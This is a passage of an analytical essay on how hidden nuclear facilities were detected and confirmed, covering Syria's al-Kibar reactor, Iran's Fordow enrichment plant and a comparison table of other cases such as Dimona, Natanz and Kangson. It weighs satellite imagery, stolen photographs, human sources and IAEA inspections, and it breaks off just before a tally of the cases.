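Al-Kibar had no visible guards and no anti-aircraft missiles nearby. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, cited this in his defence after the American briefing, asking in an interview reported by The Washington Times (2008), "Is it logical for a nuclear site to be left without protection". American analysts had once made a similar assumption, when heavy security at Baotou helped persuade them that China had a reactor there. But a builder who knows that analysts look for guards can leave them out, so a lack of security is poor evidence that a site is not nuclear.

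### Matching the photographs to the building

In spring 2007 the United States acquired dozens of photographs taken with an ordinary camera inside and outside the building at different stages of construction. They showed a reactor of the type at Yongbyon, which uses graphite to slow the neutrons and carbon dioxide gas to carry away the heat. One picture showed the steel lining of the reactor vessel, covered in small water pipes to protect the surrounding concrete. Another showed the top of the vessel before workers poured concrete around the vertical tubes for fuel and control rods. The tubes were arranged much like those at Yongbyon.

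However clear they were, such pictures could not show where the reactor was. They might have come from another country, or a forger might have made them. The CIA had let the Niger forgeries pass, but this time analysts took care to link the photographs to the building that satellites had found:

1. They compared the outside photographs with the overhead pictures and found the windows, doors and holes in the walls in the same places.
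2. They started from a photograph of the reactor top, which showed a crawlspace behind it. Other photographs allowed them to follow the crawlspace to a wall, the wall to its windows, and a ventilation duct out through one of the windows.
3. They found the same duct coming out of the same window in the overhead pictures.
4. They used dimensions from the photographs to build a three-dimensional computer model of the reactor and its surrounding rooms.

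The number of matching details matters. Suppose that an unrelated building had an even chance of matching on each of ten features, independently of the others. The chance that it would match on all ten is:

0.5^10 ≈ 0.1 percent

The route from the reactor to the duct was more convincing than the windows alone, because it connected the inside of the building with something visible from above. Builders often repeat the same window along a wall, so the windows were not independent pieces of evidence, and a forger with a satellite picture could also copy the outside. According to Oleson, a team the Americans set up to challenge the conclusion ended by saying, "If it's not a nuclear reactor, then it's a fake nuclear reactor."

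The photographs taken before the outer walls went up also showed the outline that those walls later hid, so analysts could see why the finished building had looked so ordinary.

### How Mossad got the photographs

American officials said only that they had "acquired" the pictures. Published accounts credit Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, but differ on where and when it got them.

David Makovsky's 2012 New Yorker article gives the fullest account of the operation. In early March 2007, Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, was attending an IAEA meeting in Vienna. Mossad agents entered the place where he was living, copied material from his computer and left in less than an hour. Oleson writes that they copied almost three dozen photographs of the building and installed software to keep monitoring the computer. One photograph showed Othman with Chon Chibu,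 a senior figure at Yongbyon whom American officials knew from negotiations. A Syrian number plate on a car behind them showed that the two had met in Syria, but not whether they had met at the reactor.

A book by Michael Bar-Zohar and Nissim Mishal places the break-in at a London hotel in July 2007. According to Al Majalla, the target in this version was an unnamed senior official, possibly Suleiman. A July break-in could not have produced the photographs that identified the reactor, because Mossad's director briefed the White House on them in April. Israel may have carried out a second operation, or the book may have the date wrong. Der Spiegel also placed the break-in in London but named Othman as the target. Yadlin's recent remark that the pictures came from "an operation with a Syrian scientist" fits Othman, a physicist, better than Suleiman, an army engineer. The remark does not establish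 which city the operation took place in, or whether the scientist was a victim or a helper.

If Makovsky is right, the decisive evidence was stolen material, so analysts did not have to trust an informant as they had trusted Curveball. A human source may have helped earlier. Oleson writes that Ali Reza Askari, an Iranian general who disappeared in December 2006 or February 2007, reportedly defected and confirmed that North Korea was helping a Syrian nuclear weapon programme. Nobody credits him with identifying the building. Israeli commandos also approached the site in June 2007 to take photographs and soil samples, but one account says the Syrians discovered them and the commandos returned without convincing evidence.

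### Would the cooling pipes have revealed it anyway?

Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, argued in September 2008 that the photographs had only sped up the discovery (reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar*, 2008). He said analysts had already marked the building as suspicious on satellite images. Once Syria laid pipes for a "massive cooling system" to the Euphrates in spring 2007, he said, "there would have been little doubt this was a nuclear reactor".

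The pipe layout supports him. The pipes carried river water up the canyon to an underground tank, and pumps would then send it through heat exchangers in the building. A separate pipeline would return the hot water to the river. An oil-fired power station could need such a system, but the site had no turbines, fuel storage or power lines. An irrigation or water-treatment works would have needed pipes to carry the water elsewhere. Something in the building was evidently going to produce a lot of heat without making electricity. North Korean nuclear officials were also in the region early that year.

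But analysts had already mistaken a pipeline at Kumchang-ri for part of a reactor's cooling system. The amount of water was not distinctive either. American officials thought al-Kibar was similar in size to the Yongbyon reactor. By Zhang and von Hippel's figures, a 30-megawatt reactor would need only about half a cubic metre of cooling water a second, and an irrigation pumping station can draw that much. After the bombing, Syria started to connect the pumps to a water-treatment plant a few kilometres away. If it had done this before the bombing, the pipes would have looked much less suspicious.

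Two other accounts suggest that pictures of the cooling system left room for doubt. Oleson writes that satellites had photographed a cooling station on the river, but many unknowns remained before Mossad obtained the photographs from inside the reactor. His chronology is loose, however, since he puts 18 April ten days after 8 March. Crail (2008), in *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*, reports that the IAEA examined satellite images of the site in October 2007 and could not reach a conclusion. The agency lacked the American intelligence about North Korea that Hayden had, so its examination tested only the images.

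Hayden was probably right that the pipes would have made a reactor the leading explanation. But they would have been less likely to give Bush the certainty he wanted, and they would have left little time. Syria finished the pipeline and pump house in early August 2007, and American analysts saw no further outside work that the reactor needed. The pipes had appeared two to five months earlier, if "spring" means March to May. The officials expected weeks and possibly months of testing before full operation. Yadlin recalled an Israeli estimate of about two months to start-up, but the published account of his interview does not say when that estimate was made.

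If Mossad's photographs date from early March, they therefore gave governments at most about three months' more warning than the pipes did. Waiting for the reactor to start would have been risky, because bombing it could then have spread radioactive material. Even then, heat might not have quickly confirmed that the building was a reactor, because even a modest river can hide the warmth of a reactor this size from a civilian satellite if the water mixes well.

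### What the demolition exposed

Bush preferred to expose the project and put diplomatic pressure on Syria. Israel decided to attack, and on the night of 5 September eight of its aircraft set out for al-Kibar. They destroyed the building shortly after midnight. Israel did not acknowledge the raid until March 2018.

Syrian workers covered the ruined reactor with tarpaulins, did much of their work at night and opened holes in the building, probably to take out heavy equipment. On 10 October they blew up the rest. The explosion removed the lighter parts but left the thick reinforced concrete standing and visible to satellites. Analysts saw the reactor vessel, the shielded rooms for the heat exchangers and what was probably the pool for used fuel, in the same layout as in their computer model.

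This was a better check on the photographs than the windows, because a forger could have copied the windows from a satellite picture but could not easily have known what concrete structures stood behind the walls. By the end of October the Syrians had buried the remains, and they later put up a metal building on top. The clean-up was weaker evidence, since a government might also hide the remains of another kind of secret military site.

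### What the Americans could not show

Until the briefing, outsiders had little evidence. When newspapers reported in April 2008 that officials would show pictures of a reactor core, Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008) responded, "Well, finally, some evidence." The officials divided their case into four judgements and gave a level of confidence for each.

| Judgement | Confidence | Basis |
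|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Interior photographs matched to satellite images |
| North Korea and Syria were cooperating on nuclear work | High | Contacts over about a decade |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium at the time of the bombing, higher afterwards | Visits, purchases, a suspected cargo and events after the raid |
| The reactor was for a weapon programme | Low | No other plausible use, but no sign of other weapon work |

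These judgements kept evidence apart from assessment, unlike the layered judgements of the Iraq estimate. Officials described this separation as a lesson from earlier experience. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued the same day, was firmer about the reactor's purpose, saying there was "good reason to believe" it was not peaceful.

Two parts of a plutonium programme had not been found. The reactor needed natural uranium fuel rods, and nobody could say where Syria would get them. Crail pointed out that without a known source of fuel, it was unclear when the reactor could have started. The programme also needed a reprocessing plant, and the officials knew of none in the region. A reporter told them that the project made no sense without one, and they agreed.

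Lewis doubted how much the evidence proved about North Korea's role. The case seemed to him to rest largely on the reactor's resemblance to Yongbyon, which was itself close to older designs, and he thought Syria might have done more of the work alone than the Americans assumed. He also distrusted an account in which the CIA praised its own judgement. These were reasonable objections to claims about who designed the reactor and how important the agency's work had been, but they did little to weaken the identification of the building as a reactor.

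ElBaradei, still head of the IAEA, criticised governments for withholding the information and Israel for bombing the site before his agency could check it. By the time inspectors had a reason to ask for access, Syria had removed most of the evidence.

### From "very likely" to confirmed

Syria let IAEA inspectors visit al-Kibar for one day in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli bombs, but in February 2009 the agency said the particles' chemical composition did not fit that explanation. Inspectors also reported finding graphite, but Othman denied there was any.

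In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" an undeclared reactor (Report, *IAEA finds uranium traces in Syria linked to site bombed by Israel*), and its board found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). The investigation then stalled until 2024, when Assad's government allowed sampling at three places with suspected links to the reactor.

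In September 2025, the IAEA told its members that samples from one of three places in Syria contained many particles of processed natural uranium (Shetty, 2025, *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria*). Some were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making fuel. *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past* (Stricker and Sharawi, 2026) identifies the place as Marj as-Sultan, near Damascus. The particles supported the suspicion that Syria had been processing uranium for a reactor, but because they came from a different site, they could not show what had stood at al-Kibar.

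Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government agreed to let the IAEA in. Workers began digging at al-Kibar, and inspectors returned on 29 August 2026 to see the results. In a confidential report of 1 September, the agency confirmed that the excavated cooling system was "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). From this inspection, its work elsewhere and information from Syria, the agency established that the former government had failed to declare a reactor under construction, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store.

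The report also linked one location to "planned reprocessing activities", which partly fills the gap in the American case of 2008. Al Majalla notes that the agency did not say Syria had operated a reprocessing plant or separated plutonium. The IAEA's current head, Rafael Grossi, told reporters on 7 September that a reactor of this type was very efficient at producing material for weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026). A suitable reactor and a plan for reprocessing strengthen the case for a military purpose, but they are not direct evidence of work on a bomb.

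### The uranium store

The missing fuel was found at another site, outside Damascus. Syria told the IAEA about the site in a letter of 17 July 2026, and inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* lists 55 tonnes in fuel rods and the rest in scrap and waste. Crail had asked where the fuel would come from, and the agency says a plant in Syria made it for the reactor. The published accounts do not show how much of the fuel was ready by September 2007.

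No public evidence shows that satellite images had ever singled out this store, though outside analysts had used them to examine other places. By 2011 the Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Image Shows Suspected Uranium Conversion Plant in Syria* had pointed to Marj as-Sultan and a site near Masyaf, both apparently on military storage depots. Carnegie Endowment (2013) reported that the IAEA had no firm information on the fuel's location and that speculation centred on Marj as-Sultan. A 2015 imagery brief quoted by NK News had "no new information" about the uranium. Inspectors visited Marj as-Sultan in 2024, but Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* (2026) reports that the agency first learned of the store in July 2026, so the two are evidently different places.

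Governments may have known more. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes "Site 99", which Israel had watched closely for two years. Israeli officials said Assad's government had kept nuclear material from the al-Kibar project there. Israel bombed the site's entrances soon after Assad fell. When American officials raised the matter with the new government, the Syrians reportedly said they had not known the material was there. If Site 99 is the store that Syria formally disclosed to the IAEA, Syria first heard of its contents from foreigners.

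The timing suggests that they are the same place. Axios reported on 10 August that Syria and the IAEA had reached an agreement about Site 99 three weeks earlier, within days of Syria's letter. But American officials spoke of yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore, while inspectors found metal. The IAEA has not used the name "Site 99", and Stricker and Sharawi considered the connection unclear. The Alma Center's *Syria* mentions a missile facility called "Project 99", which the Israeli research centre had identified in 2023. That facility is north of Homs, far from Damascus, and the centre could not say whether it was Site 99.

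Even if the two sites are the same, Axios does not explain how Israel first learned what was inside. Israel later detected movement near Site 99, possibly with satellites or aircraft, but by then it already knew where to look. A uranium store gives a camera very little to find. Uranium metal weighs about 19 tonnes per cubic metre, so the volume of the metal alone is:

73 tonnes ÷ 19 tonnes per cubic metre ≈ 3.8 cubic metres

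Racks, containers and the cladding on the rods would take up more room, but the whole stock could still fit in an ordinary warehouse. Storing it requires no reactor hall, cooling pipes or large power supply, and natural uranium gives off hardly any heat.

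## Fordow: an enrichment plant in a mountain watched for three years

Iran put its second enrichment plant, Fordow, in tunnels under a mountain near Qom, where the plant itself could not be photographed from above. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed it on 25 September 2009. Their intelligence agencies had watched the mountain since 2006, but the Americans were not highly confident that it hid a nuclear plant until 2009.

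### A hard target

A small centrifuge plant in a tunnel is close to the hardest target for remote sensing. American officials believed that Fordow would hold about 3,000 centrifuges, which would draw about 90 kilowatts at the 30 watts per machine implied by a National Research Council estimate. Enrichment releases no krypton-85, and a diagram in the BBC's *Damaged or destroyed* shows the tunnels 80 to 90 metres below the surface, far too deep for a thermal camera to detect.

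Satellites can photograph a tunnel's entrances, the trucks and any buildings outside, but these look much the same whatever the tunnel is for. Iran had many tunnels, and *Waiting for Answers on Fordo* (Barzashka and Oelrich, 2009) noted many similar excavations in the same area.

They also describe how outside experts struggled to locate the plant after the announcement. Western diplomats had told reporters that it was in a mountain on a former missile site northeast of Qom, beside the highway to Aliabad. Even with those directions, the experts needed days to produce satellite images of possible sites. Iran then added to the confusion by naming the plant after Fordo, a village 50 kilometres south of Qom, to honour the villagers who died in the Iran-Iraq war.

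### Expecting a second plant

Western governments had expected such a plant since the exposure of Natanz. American officials explained why in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). Inspectors at Natanz would notice if Iran made weapon-grade uranium there, and if Iran expelled them, everyone would assume it was doing so. A second, secret plant was therefore the "obvious option", and American and allied agencies had spent several years looking for one.

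This was an argument about what Iran might want, and similar reasoning had misled American analysts about Iraq in 2002. At Fordow they were slower to treat ambiguous signs as proof.

TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* traces the first suspicion to 2006, when the CIA noticed that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery to the mountain. An American official told the magazine that analysts "considered a number of alternatives", because Iran was suspected of having several secret laboratories and workshops. Roland Jacquard, a security consultant in Paris, said some analysts thought the site could be a decoy, meant to distract the West while Iran worked elsewhere.

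The battery was a reason to look at the mountain but gave little indication of what was inside. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, later pointed out that a nearby base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, had anti-aircraft missiles. Security had already proved a poor guide to a site's purpose at Baotou and al-Kibar.

### From suspicion to high confidence

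Leon Panetta heard about the site in January 2009, shortly before he became head of the CIA. He told TIME that the agency then spent months trying to get better intelligence and "conducting covert operations into that area". He would not describe the operations or explain how the agency had concluded the site was nuclear. Jacquard, an outside consultant, said doubts faded as American and European agencies shared what they knew, and that the Americans could also draw on "the infiltration of Iranian computers". The officials TIME quoted did not confirm this.

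Officials gave other details at the White House briefing and in the US State Department's cable to American embassies, *Existence of a Covert Uranium Enrichment Facility in Iran* (2009). They did not name their sources, so the right-hand column of this table is inferred from what a satellite could have seen.

| What American officials reported | Probable source |
|---|---|
| Iran moved an anti-aircraft battery to the mountain in 2006 | Overhead imagery |
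| Construction lasted several years, and support buildings were still going up | Overhead imagery |
| The plant would hold about 3,000 centrifuges | People or stolen documents |
| Workers were installing the infrastructure for centrifuges in early 2009 | People, stolen documents or covert operations |
| Only the most senior officials of Iran's atomic energy organisation knew of the site | People or intercepted messages |
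| Iran had learned that the plant was no longer secret | People or intercepted messages |

Even this information had gaps. The cable admitted that the United States did not know which type of centrifuge Iran would install.

A reporter at the briefing asked whether centrifuges, piping or something else had settled the question. The official would not say, but claimed to have had information "from the very beginning" that Iran intended a secret centrifuge plant. The governments had waited to go public because a site at an early stage of construction "could have multiple uses". The official's claim is hard to reconcile with TIME's account, in which analysts at first did not know what Iran was building.

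A British spy might explain the difference. In May 2023 the New York Times reported that Alireza Akbari, a former Iranian deputy defence minister whom Iran had hanged that January, had worked for British intelligence since 2004. According to The Irish Times' *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts* (2023), a senior British official flew to Tel Aviv in April 2008 to tell the Israelis that Britain had a well-placed source in Iran. Arab News' *Former Iranian politician executed in January was UK spy* (2023) adds that this source had allowed Britain to identify Fordow.

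If so, Britain knew what was inside the mountain about a year before the Americans were confident. But Iran Daily noted that Britain has never publicly acknowledged that Akbari was its spy, and The Iran Primer described a recording in which he said that his interrogators had tortured him into a false confession. Even if the story is true, American analysts had good reason after Curveball to want more than one person's word.

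In a 2009 article for Inter Press Service, the journalist Gareth Porter doubted that the United States had known about the plant for long. He pointed to an American intelligence estimate of November 2007, according to which Iran's covert enrichment work had probably stopped in 2003 and "probably had not been restarted through at least mid-2007". An unnamed intelligence source told him that the full, secret text mentioned no evidence of a second enrichment site. The mountain was just one of many tunnel sites that the United States was watching. Barzashka and Oelrich also saw a conflict with the 2007 estimate, and concluded that either the Americans had been unsure what Iran was building or the work had started later.

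Porter's objection is persuasive against the claim that American agencies had known about an enrichment plant for three years, because they had known only that the mountain was suspicious. Satellites probably drew attention to the site and showed where it was, but identifying it as an enrichment plant required information from inside the programme. The public record doesn't show how much of that information came from Akbari, computers or covert operations.

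### Iran's letter of 21 September 2009

In the summer of 2009, American, British and French intelligence agencies prepared a joint presentation for the IAEA about the plant. According to TIME, the White House planned to reveal the site if Iran refused to join talks with six major powers.

Iran wrote to the IAEA first, on 21 September. It said it was building a "pilot-scale" plant to enrich uranium to 5 percent and promised more information "in an appropriate and due time". The three governments briefed the agency on 24 September and made their announcement the next day.

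American officials believed that Iran had disclosed the plant because it had discovered that its secret was out. But according to Porter, in an official question-and-answer sheet issued on the day of the announcement, the answer to why Iran had disclosed it was "We do not know."

An Iranian exile group was publicising other suspected weapon sites around the same time. The State Department told its embassies that it did not believe any of these sites was the plant near Qom.

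### When did construction begin?

The start date mattered legally. In February 2003, after Natanz was exposed, Iran had agreed to declare any new plant as soon as it decided to build one. On 29 March 2007 it announced a return to the old 180-day rule. The IAEA held that Iran could not make this change alone. The Americans added that work at Fordow had started before March 2007, so Iran had broken the rule even if the change were valid.

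Once outsiders knew where the plant was, they could search old commercial satellite images for the start of construction. Brannan (2009), in *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*, found no construction activity in an image from 10 June 2006. An image from 17 June 2007 showed work under way and a large amount of building material.

Iran had told the IAEA that construction began in the second half of 2007. The June picture shows work under way only two weeks before that, but Brannan thought the quantity of material meant work had begun at least several weeks earlier, possibly months. Salehi gave a later date than Iran had given the IAEA, saying his organisation started building only after it took over a military ammunition dump in 2008.

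The pictures could not settle the legal argument because they do not show whether work began before or after Iran renounced the stricter rule on 29 March 2007. They were taken 372 days apart, the second one 80 days after that date. Work could have begun a few weeks before the second picture, when Iran had already renounced the rule, or four months before it, when Iran had not yet done so.

Older images showed covered tunnel entrances at the same spot, which the IAEA dated to between 2002 and 2004. Iran said it had dug "contingency centers" for various organisations because of the threat of military attack, and had later given this one to the atomic energy organisation. Brannan also thought Iran might have chosen an existing tunnel on a military base. Satellites could not have recorded when Iran decided to put centrifuges in an empty tunnel, because the decision would have changed nothing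 outside.

### Inside the tunnels

IAEA inspectors first entered Fordow on 25 October 2009. They found a plant at an advanced stage of construction but without centrifuges, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009). The visit confirmed that Fordow was for enrichment, as Iran had already admitted, but it remained unclear whether Iran had meant to make reactor fuel or weapon material.

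The plant's size suggested that it was meant for weapons. American officials said that 3,000 centrifuges were too few to supply a power reactor but could make enough weapon-grade uranium for "a bomb or two a year". Iran Watch notes that the Federation of American Scientists thought the plant too small to be useful even for weapons, while the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) estimated its potential output at up to twice the federation's figure.

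According to *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, by Albright, Pabian and Stricker, inspectors also found that the piping in one hall fitted Iran's declaration. In the other hall, workers were tearing the piping out and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the centrifuges. The Iranians said they had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens for heating the uranium containers. Two weeks later, all the piping in that hall was gone.

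Some inspectors suspected that Iran was hurriedly converting a plant designed to produce weapon-grade uranium. Highly enriched uranium has to be kept in small containers, because too much in one place can start a chain reaction. A plant fed with natural uranium uses much larger containers, which would not have fitted in the original space. The inspectors therefore thought that the first hall was meant to enrich uranium to 20 percent and the second to enrich it further, to 90 percent. Albright and colleagues find this explanation the most convincing but acknowledge that some evidence contradicts it.

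### The Al Ghadir project

In early 2018 Israel seized an archive from Iran's nuclear weapon programme. It contained a photograph of buildings under construction at a site called Al Ghadir. Albright and colleagues matched the buildings to Fordow's support area and dated the picture to 2004 or earlier. They also laid tunnel diagrams from the archive over a satellite image and found that the entrances lined up.

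The documents describe Al Ghadir as part of the Amad Plan, Iran's programme in the early 2000s to build five nuclear weapons that missiles could carry. Construction began as early as 2002. The plant was to start with uranium already enriched to about 3 percent, which would roughly triple its output of weapon-grade uranium. It would produce enough for at least one or two weapons a year.

As far as Albright and colleagues could determine, neither Western intelligence nor the IAEA had known of the project before 2018. Commercial satellites had photographed the tunnel entrances by 2004, two years before the battery arrived. Anyone could have bought those pictures, but nobody had a reason to single out that mountain, so Fordow went undetected in those years.

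The archive came from Israel, which had a strong interest in exposing Iran, but the match between its diagrams and independent satellite images supports it. The documents also undercut Iran's claim that it had merely reused a military shelter. They do not cover what happened to the plant after Iran reorganised the Amad Plan in 2003. The images show entrances built by 2004, no visible work in June 2006 and construction again a year later, which suggests a pause. A pause would also fit the American estimate that covert enrichment work had stopped in 2003, although the analysts who wrote it apparently did not know about this plant.

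### What the craters showed in 2025

By the time Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Fordow was, in the BBC's words, "probably the most spied-on place on the planet". Satellite pictures taken after the American strike of 22 June showed craters above the suspected positions of a ventilation shaft and the centrifuge hall. They showed no sign that the mountain had caved in, which suggested that the bombs had not reached the hall. The shock could still have wrecked many of the centrifuges, which are very sensitive while spinning.

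In a leaked early assessment, the DIA judged with low confidence that the strikes had set the programme back by only months. The BBC expected that a better estimate would require seismic measurements, informers and intercepted conversations as well as images. Satellite images also showed a line of trucks at Fordow just before the strike, but not what they carried.

The whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium was the more pressing question. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. Using the agency's significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235, that comes to:

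440.9 kg × 0.60 ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

Iran stores the uranium as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that is fed into centrifuges and is solid at room temperature. The whole stock would have a volume of about 0.13 cubic metres. Iran must divide it among many containers for safety, but a few trucks could still move it.

The IAEA confirmed in February 2026 that Iran had kept some of this uranium in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) describes commercial satellite images that show regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. The vehicles could have been removing uranium, bringing more in or clearing rubble. The report also mentions activity at Natanz and Fordow, but says the agency could not confirm its nature or purpose without access.

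### New strikes in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and this time satellite images showed damage that the IAEA had missed. On 2 March the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign of damage to any nuclear installation. The same day, the Institute for Science and International Security published pictures from Vantor showing three destroyed buildings at Natanz (Reuters, *Satellite imagery shows apparent attack on Iranian nuclear site, report says*, 2026). Two had covered the staff entrances to the underground centrifuge halls, and the third had covered the only vehicle ramp. David Albright, the institute's founder, thought Grossi had probably relied on older pictures. The IAEA saw the damage in its own images on 3 March.

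The pictures narrowed the time of the strikes to less than a day, but Albright could not tell which country had carried them out. His institute suggested that the attackers might have hit the entrances because the halls still held centrifuges that Iran could recover. Pictures of the entrances cannot show what the attackers knew, so this is a guess.

In June a diplomat told AFP that the agency had seen "no more movement" at sites such as Isfahan and Natanz since the war began, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*. This would be reassuring if the uranium was still in the tunnels when the war started, but it doesn't rule out that Iran had moved some earlier.

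By September there was new movement at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz that inspectors have never entered. Iran began moving sensitive work underground after saboteurs attacked a centrifuge workshop in 2020. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes the mountain as a possible place for Iran to rebuild its centrifuge programme. But Grossi said the agency had nothing concrete on what Iran might be doing there, according to Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026).

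### A declared plant that inspectors cannot find

Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, but the agency does not know its exact location. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. The institute believes the plant was to be inside the Isfahan tunnels, and diplomats have said the same. In February 2026 Iran said the plant had been attacked, but did not say where it was or whether it held nuclear material. In November the agency still did not know, and told its members it was "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

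Inspectors could check very little else. Of the 22 nuclear facilities Iran has declared, the 2025 strikes left 13 undamaged, and Iran let the IAEA into 12 of those before the 2026 war. Since then, all the inspections reported in June and November have been at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that the agency cannot give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. The agency also cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has for another plant like Fordow, because it has had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make them.

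Iran argues that inspections could help its enemies choose targets. In a statement reported in November 2026 (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, The Jerusalem Post), Iran said there was no guarantee that the United States would not use the inspectors' findings for further attacks. It also complained that the United States, which has some of the best spy satellites in the world, was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme.

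## How often physical signatures or human sources exposed hidden facilities

At Fordow, satellites drew attention to the mountain, but analysts needed information from inside the programme to learn what it held. It is hard to judge from the best-known cases alone whether this pattern is typical. Adding six other cases makes the count less selective, though still far from complete.

### Six further cases

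Israel began building its reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, in about 1958. Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that the CIA learned of a Norwegian sale of heavy water to Israel and that American analysts rated Dimona a "probable" nuclear weapon site by 1960. Aerial photographs may have come first, because the CIA photo interpreter Dino Brugioni later recalled that U-2 aircraft had photographed the construction in 1958, before the sale. President Kennedy pressed for inspections twice a year, but Israel kept them few and short. In the 1980s American intelligence credited Israel with 20 to 30 weapons. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former employee at Dimona, gave a London newspaper photographs and an account that pointed to 100 to 200. American analysts had identified the site early but underestimated the number of weapons it produced at least threefold.

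In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. A Soviet satellite had photographed the site, and American pictures soon showed it too. South Africa abandoned the test under diplomatic pressure. Some writers suspect that Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for Moscow, had told the Soviets where to look. IAEA inspectors saw the test shafts in 1993, after South Africa admitted that it had built nuclear weapons.

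Satellites had little to photograph of Libya's nuclear programme. Libya was buying a centrifuge plant in parts from A. Q. Khan's network, and much of the equipment was still in crates when American and British intelligence arranged the seizure of a shipment in October 2003. Hansen credits the seizure to information from the CIA's Swiss agents in the network. Libya renounced the programme that December and admitted inspectors.

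In November 2010 North Korea showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon that held about 2,000 centrifuges. An engineer told him that they were arranged in six cascades, and Hecker gave the average enrichment as 3.5 percent, according to the Washington Institute. His hosts said that construction had begun in April 2009. The hall was in the country's most closely watched nuclear centre, but Decision Sciences, a company that sells detection equipment, notes that it stayed hidden until that tour. Outsiders already suspected that North Korea was enriching uranium somewhere. In remarks published in December 2009, Khan said it might have had 3,000 centrifuges or more by 2002, which would mean that those machines were first kept at another site.

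One candidate is Kangson, a large building on the edge of Pyongyang. Researchers and journalists publicly identified it as a suspected enrichment plant in 2018, about 16 years after construction began. American intelligence had reportedly watched it for much of that time, but nobody has published how the agencies learned its purpose. Some analysts thought it made centrifuge parts instead of enriching uranium. In September 2024 North Korea released photographs of Kim Jong Un among rows of centrifuges. The IAEA judged that the hall in the pictures was consistent with the Kangson building, which no inspector has entered.

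The Chinese missile silos were much easier to find. In the summer of 2021, private researchers discovered two large fields of them under construction in western China. Using pictures from the firm Planet, researchers at the Federation of American Scientists found more than 100 suspected silos in the second field about five months after work there began, according to Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg in Good Authority. By contrast, the Federation's *China’s Expanding Missile Training Area* describes a single suspected silo, begun in 2016, that China hid under a large building for several years. China also covered silos in the new fields, but the rows of similar domes in the desert helped analysts recognise what was underneath.

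### The cases side by side

"People" in the table means agents, defectors, exiles and returned workers. A question mark means that accounts conflict or the entry is an inference. The last column gives the time from the start of construction until outsiders first correctly identified the facility, or until it was publicly identified if the earlier date is secret.

| Site | Cue | Location | Identification | Confirmation | Time to identification |
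|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomsk | People | People | Uranium dust and imagery | Later disclosure | 8 years |
| Soviet centrifuges at Verkh Neyvinsk | None by 1964 | Site already known | Missed | Later disclosure | Over 7 years |
| Lanzhou | Not public | Imagery? | Imagery | Infrared flights | 5 years or less? |
| Jinkouhe | Imagery? | Imagery | Imagery | Later disclosure | Unknown |
| Dimona | Purchase or imagery | Imagery? | Imagery and other reports? | Former employee | 2–3 years? |
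| South African test site | Imagery? | Imagery | Imagery | Inspectors | 1–2 years? |
| Tarmiya | People | Imagery | People | Inspectors | At least 17 months |
| Natanz | Purchases or imagery | Imagery? | Imagery and purchases? | Inspectors | 1–2 years? |
| Libya | People? | People? | People? | Inspectors | No finished plant |
| Al-Kibar | Not public | Regional tip, then imagery | Stolen photographs | Inspectors | About 6 years? |
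| Fordow | Imagery? | Imagery | People or stolen documents? | Inspectors | Up to 7 years |
| Yongbyon enrichment hall | Purchases? | Owner | Owner | Visitors | 19 months |
| Kangson | Not public | Not public | Not public | Owner's photographs? | Up to 16 years? |
| Chinese silos | Imagery | Imagery | Imagery | No visit | 5 months? |
| Kumchang-ri | Imagery | Imagery | False alarm | Inspectors disproved it | – |
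| Second North Korean reprocessing plant | Air samples | Never found | False alarm? | Never settled | – |
| Iraqi weapon sites, 2002 | Purchases and imagery | Imagery | False alarm | Inspectors disproved it | – |
| Matiran, Tehran | People | People | False alarm | Public images and a contractor | – |

The 14 real cases divide as follows, with the doubtful entries counted under their most likely heading.

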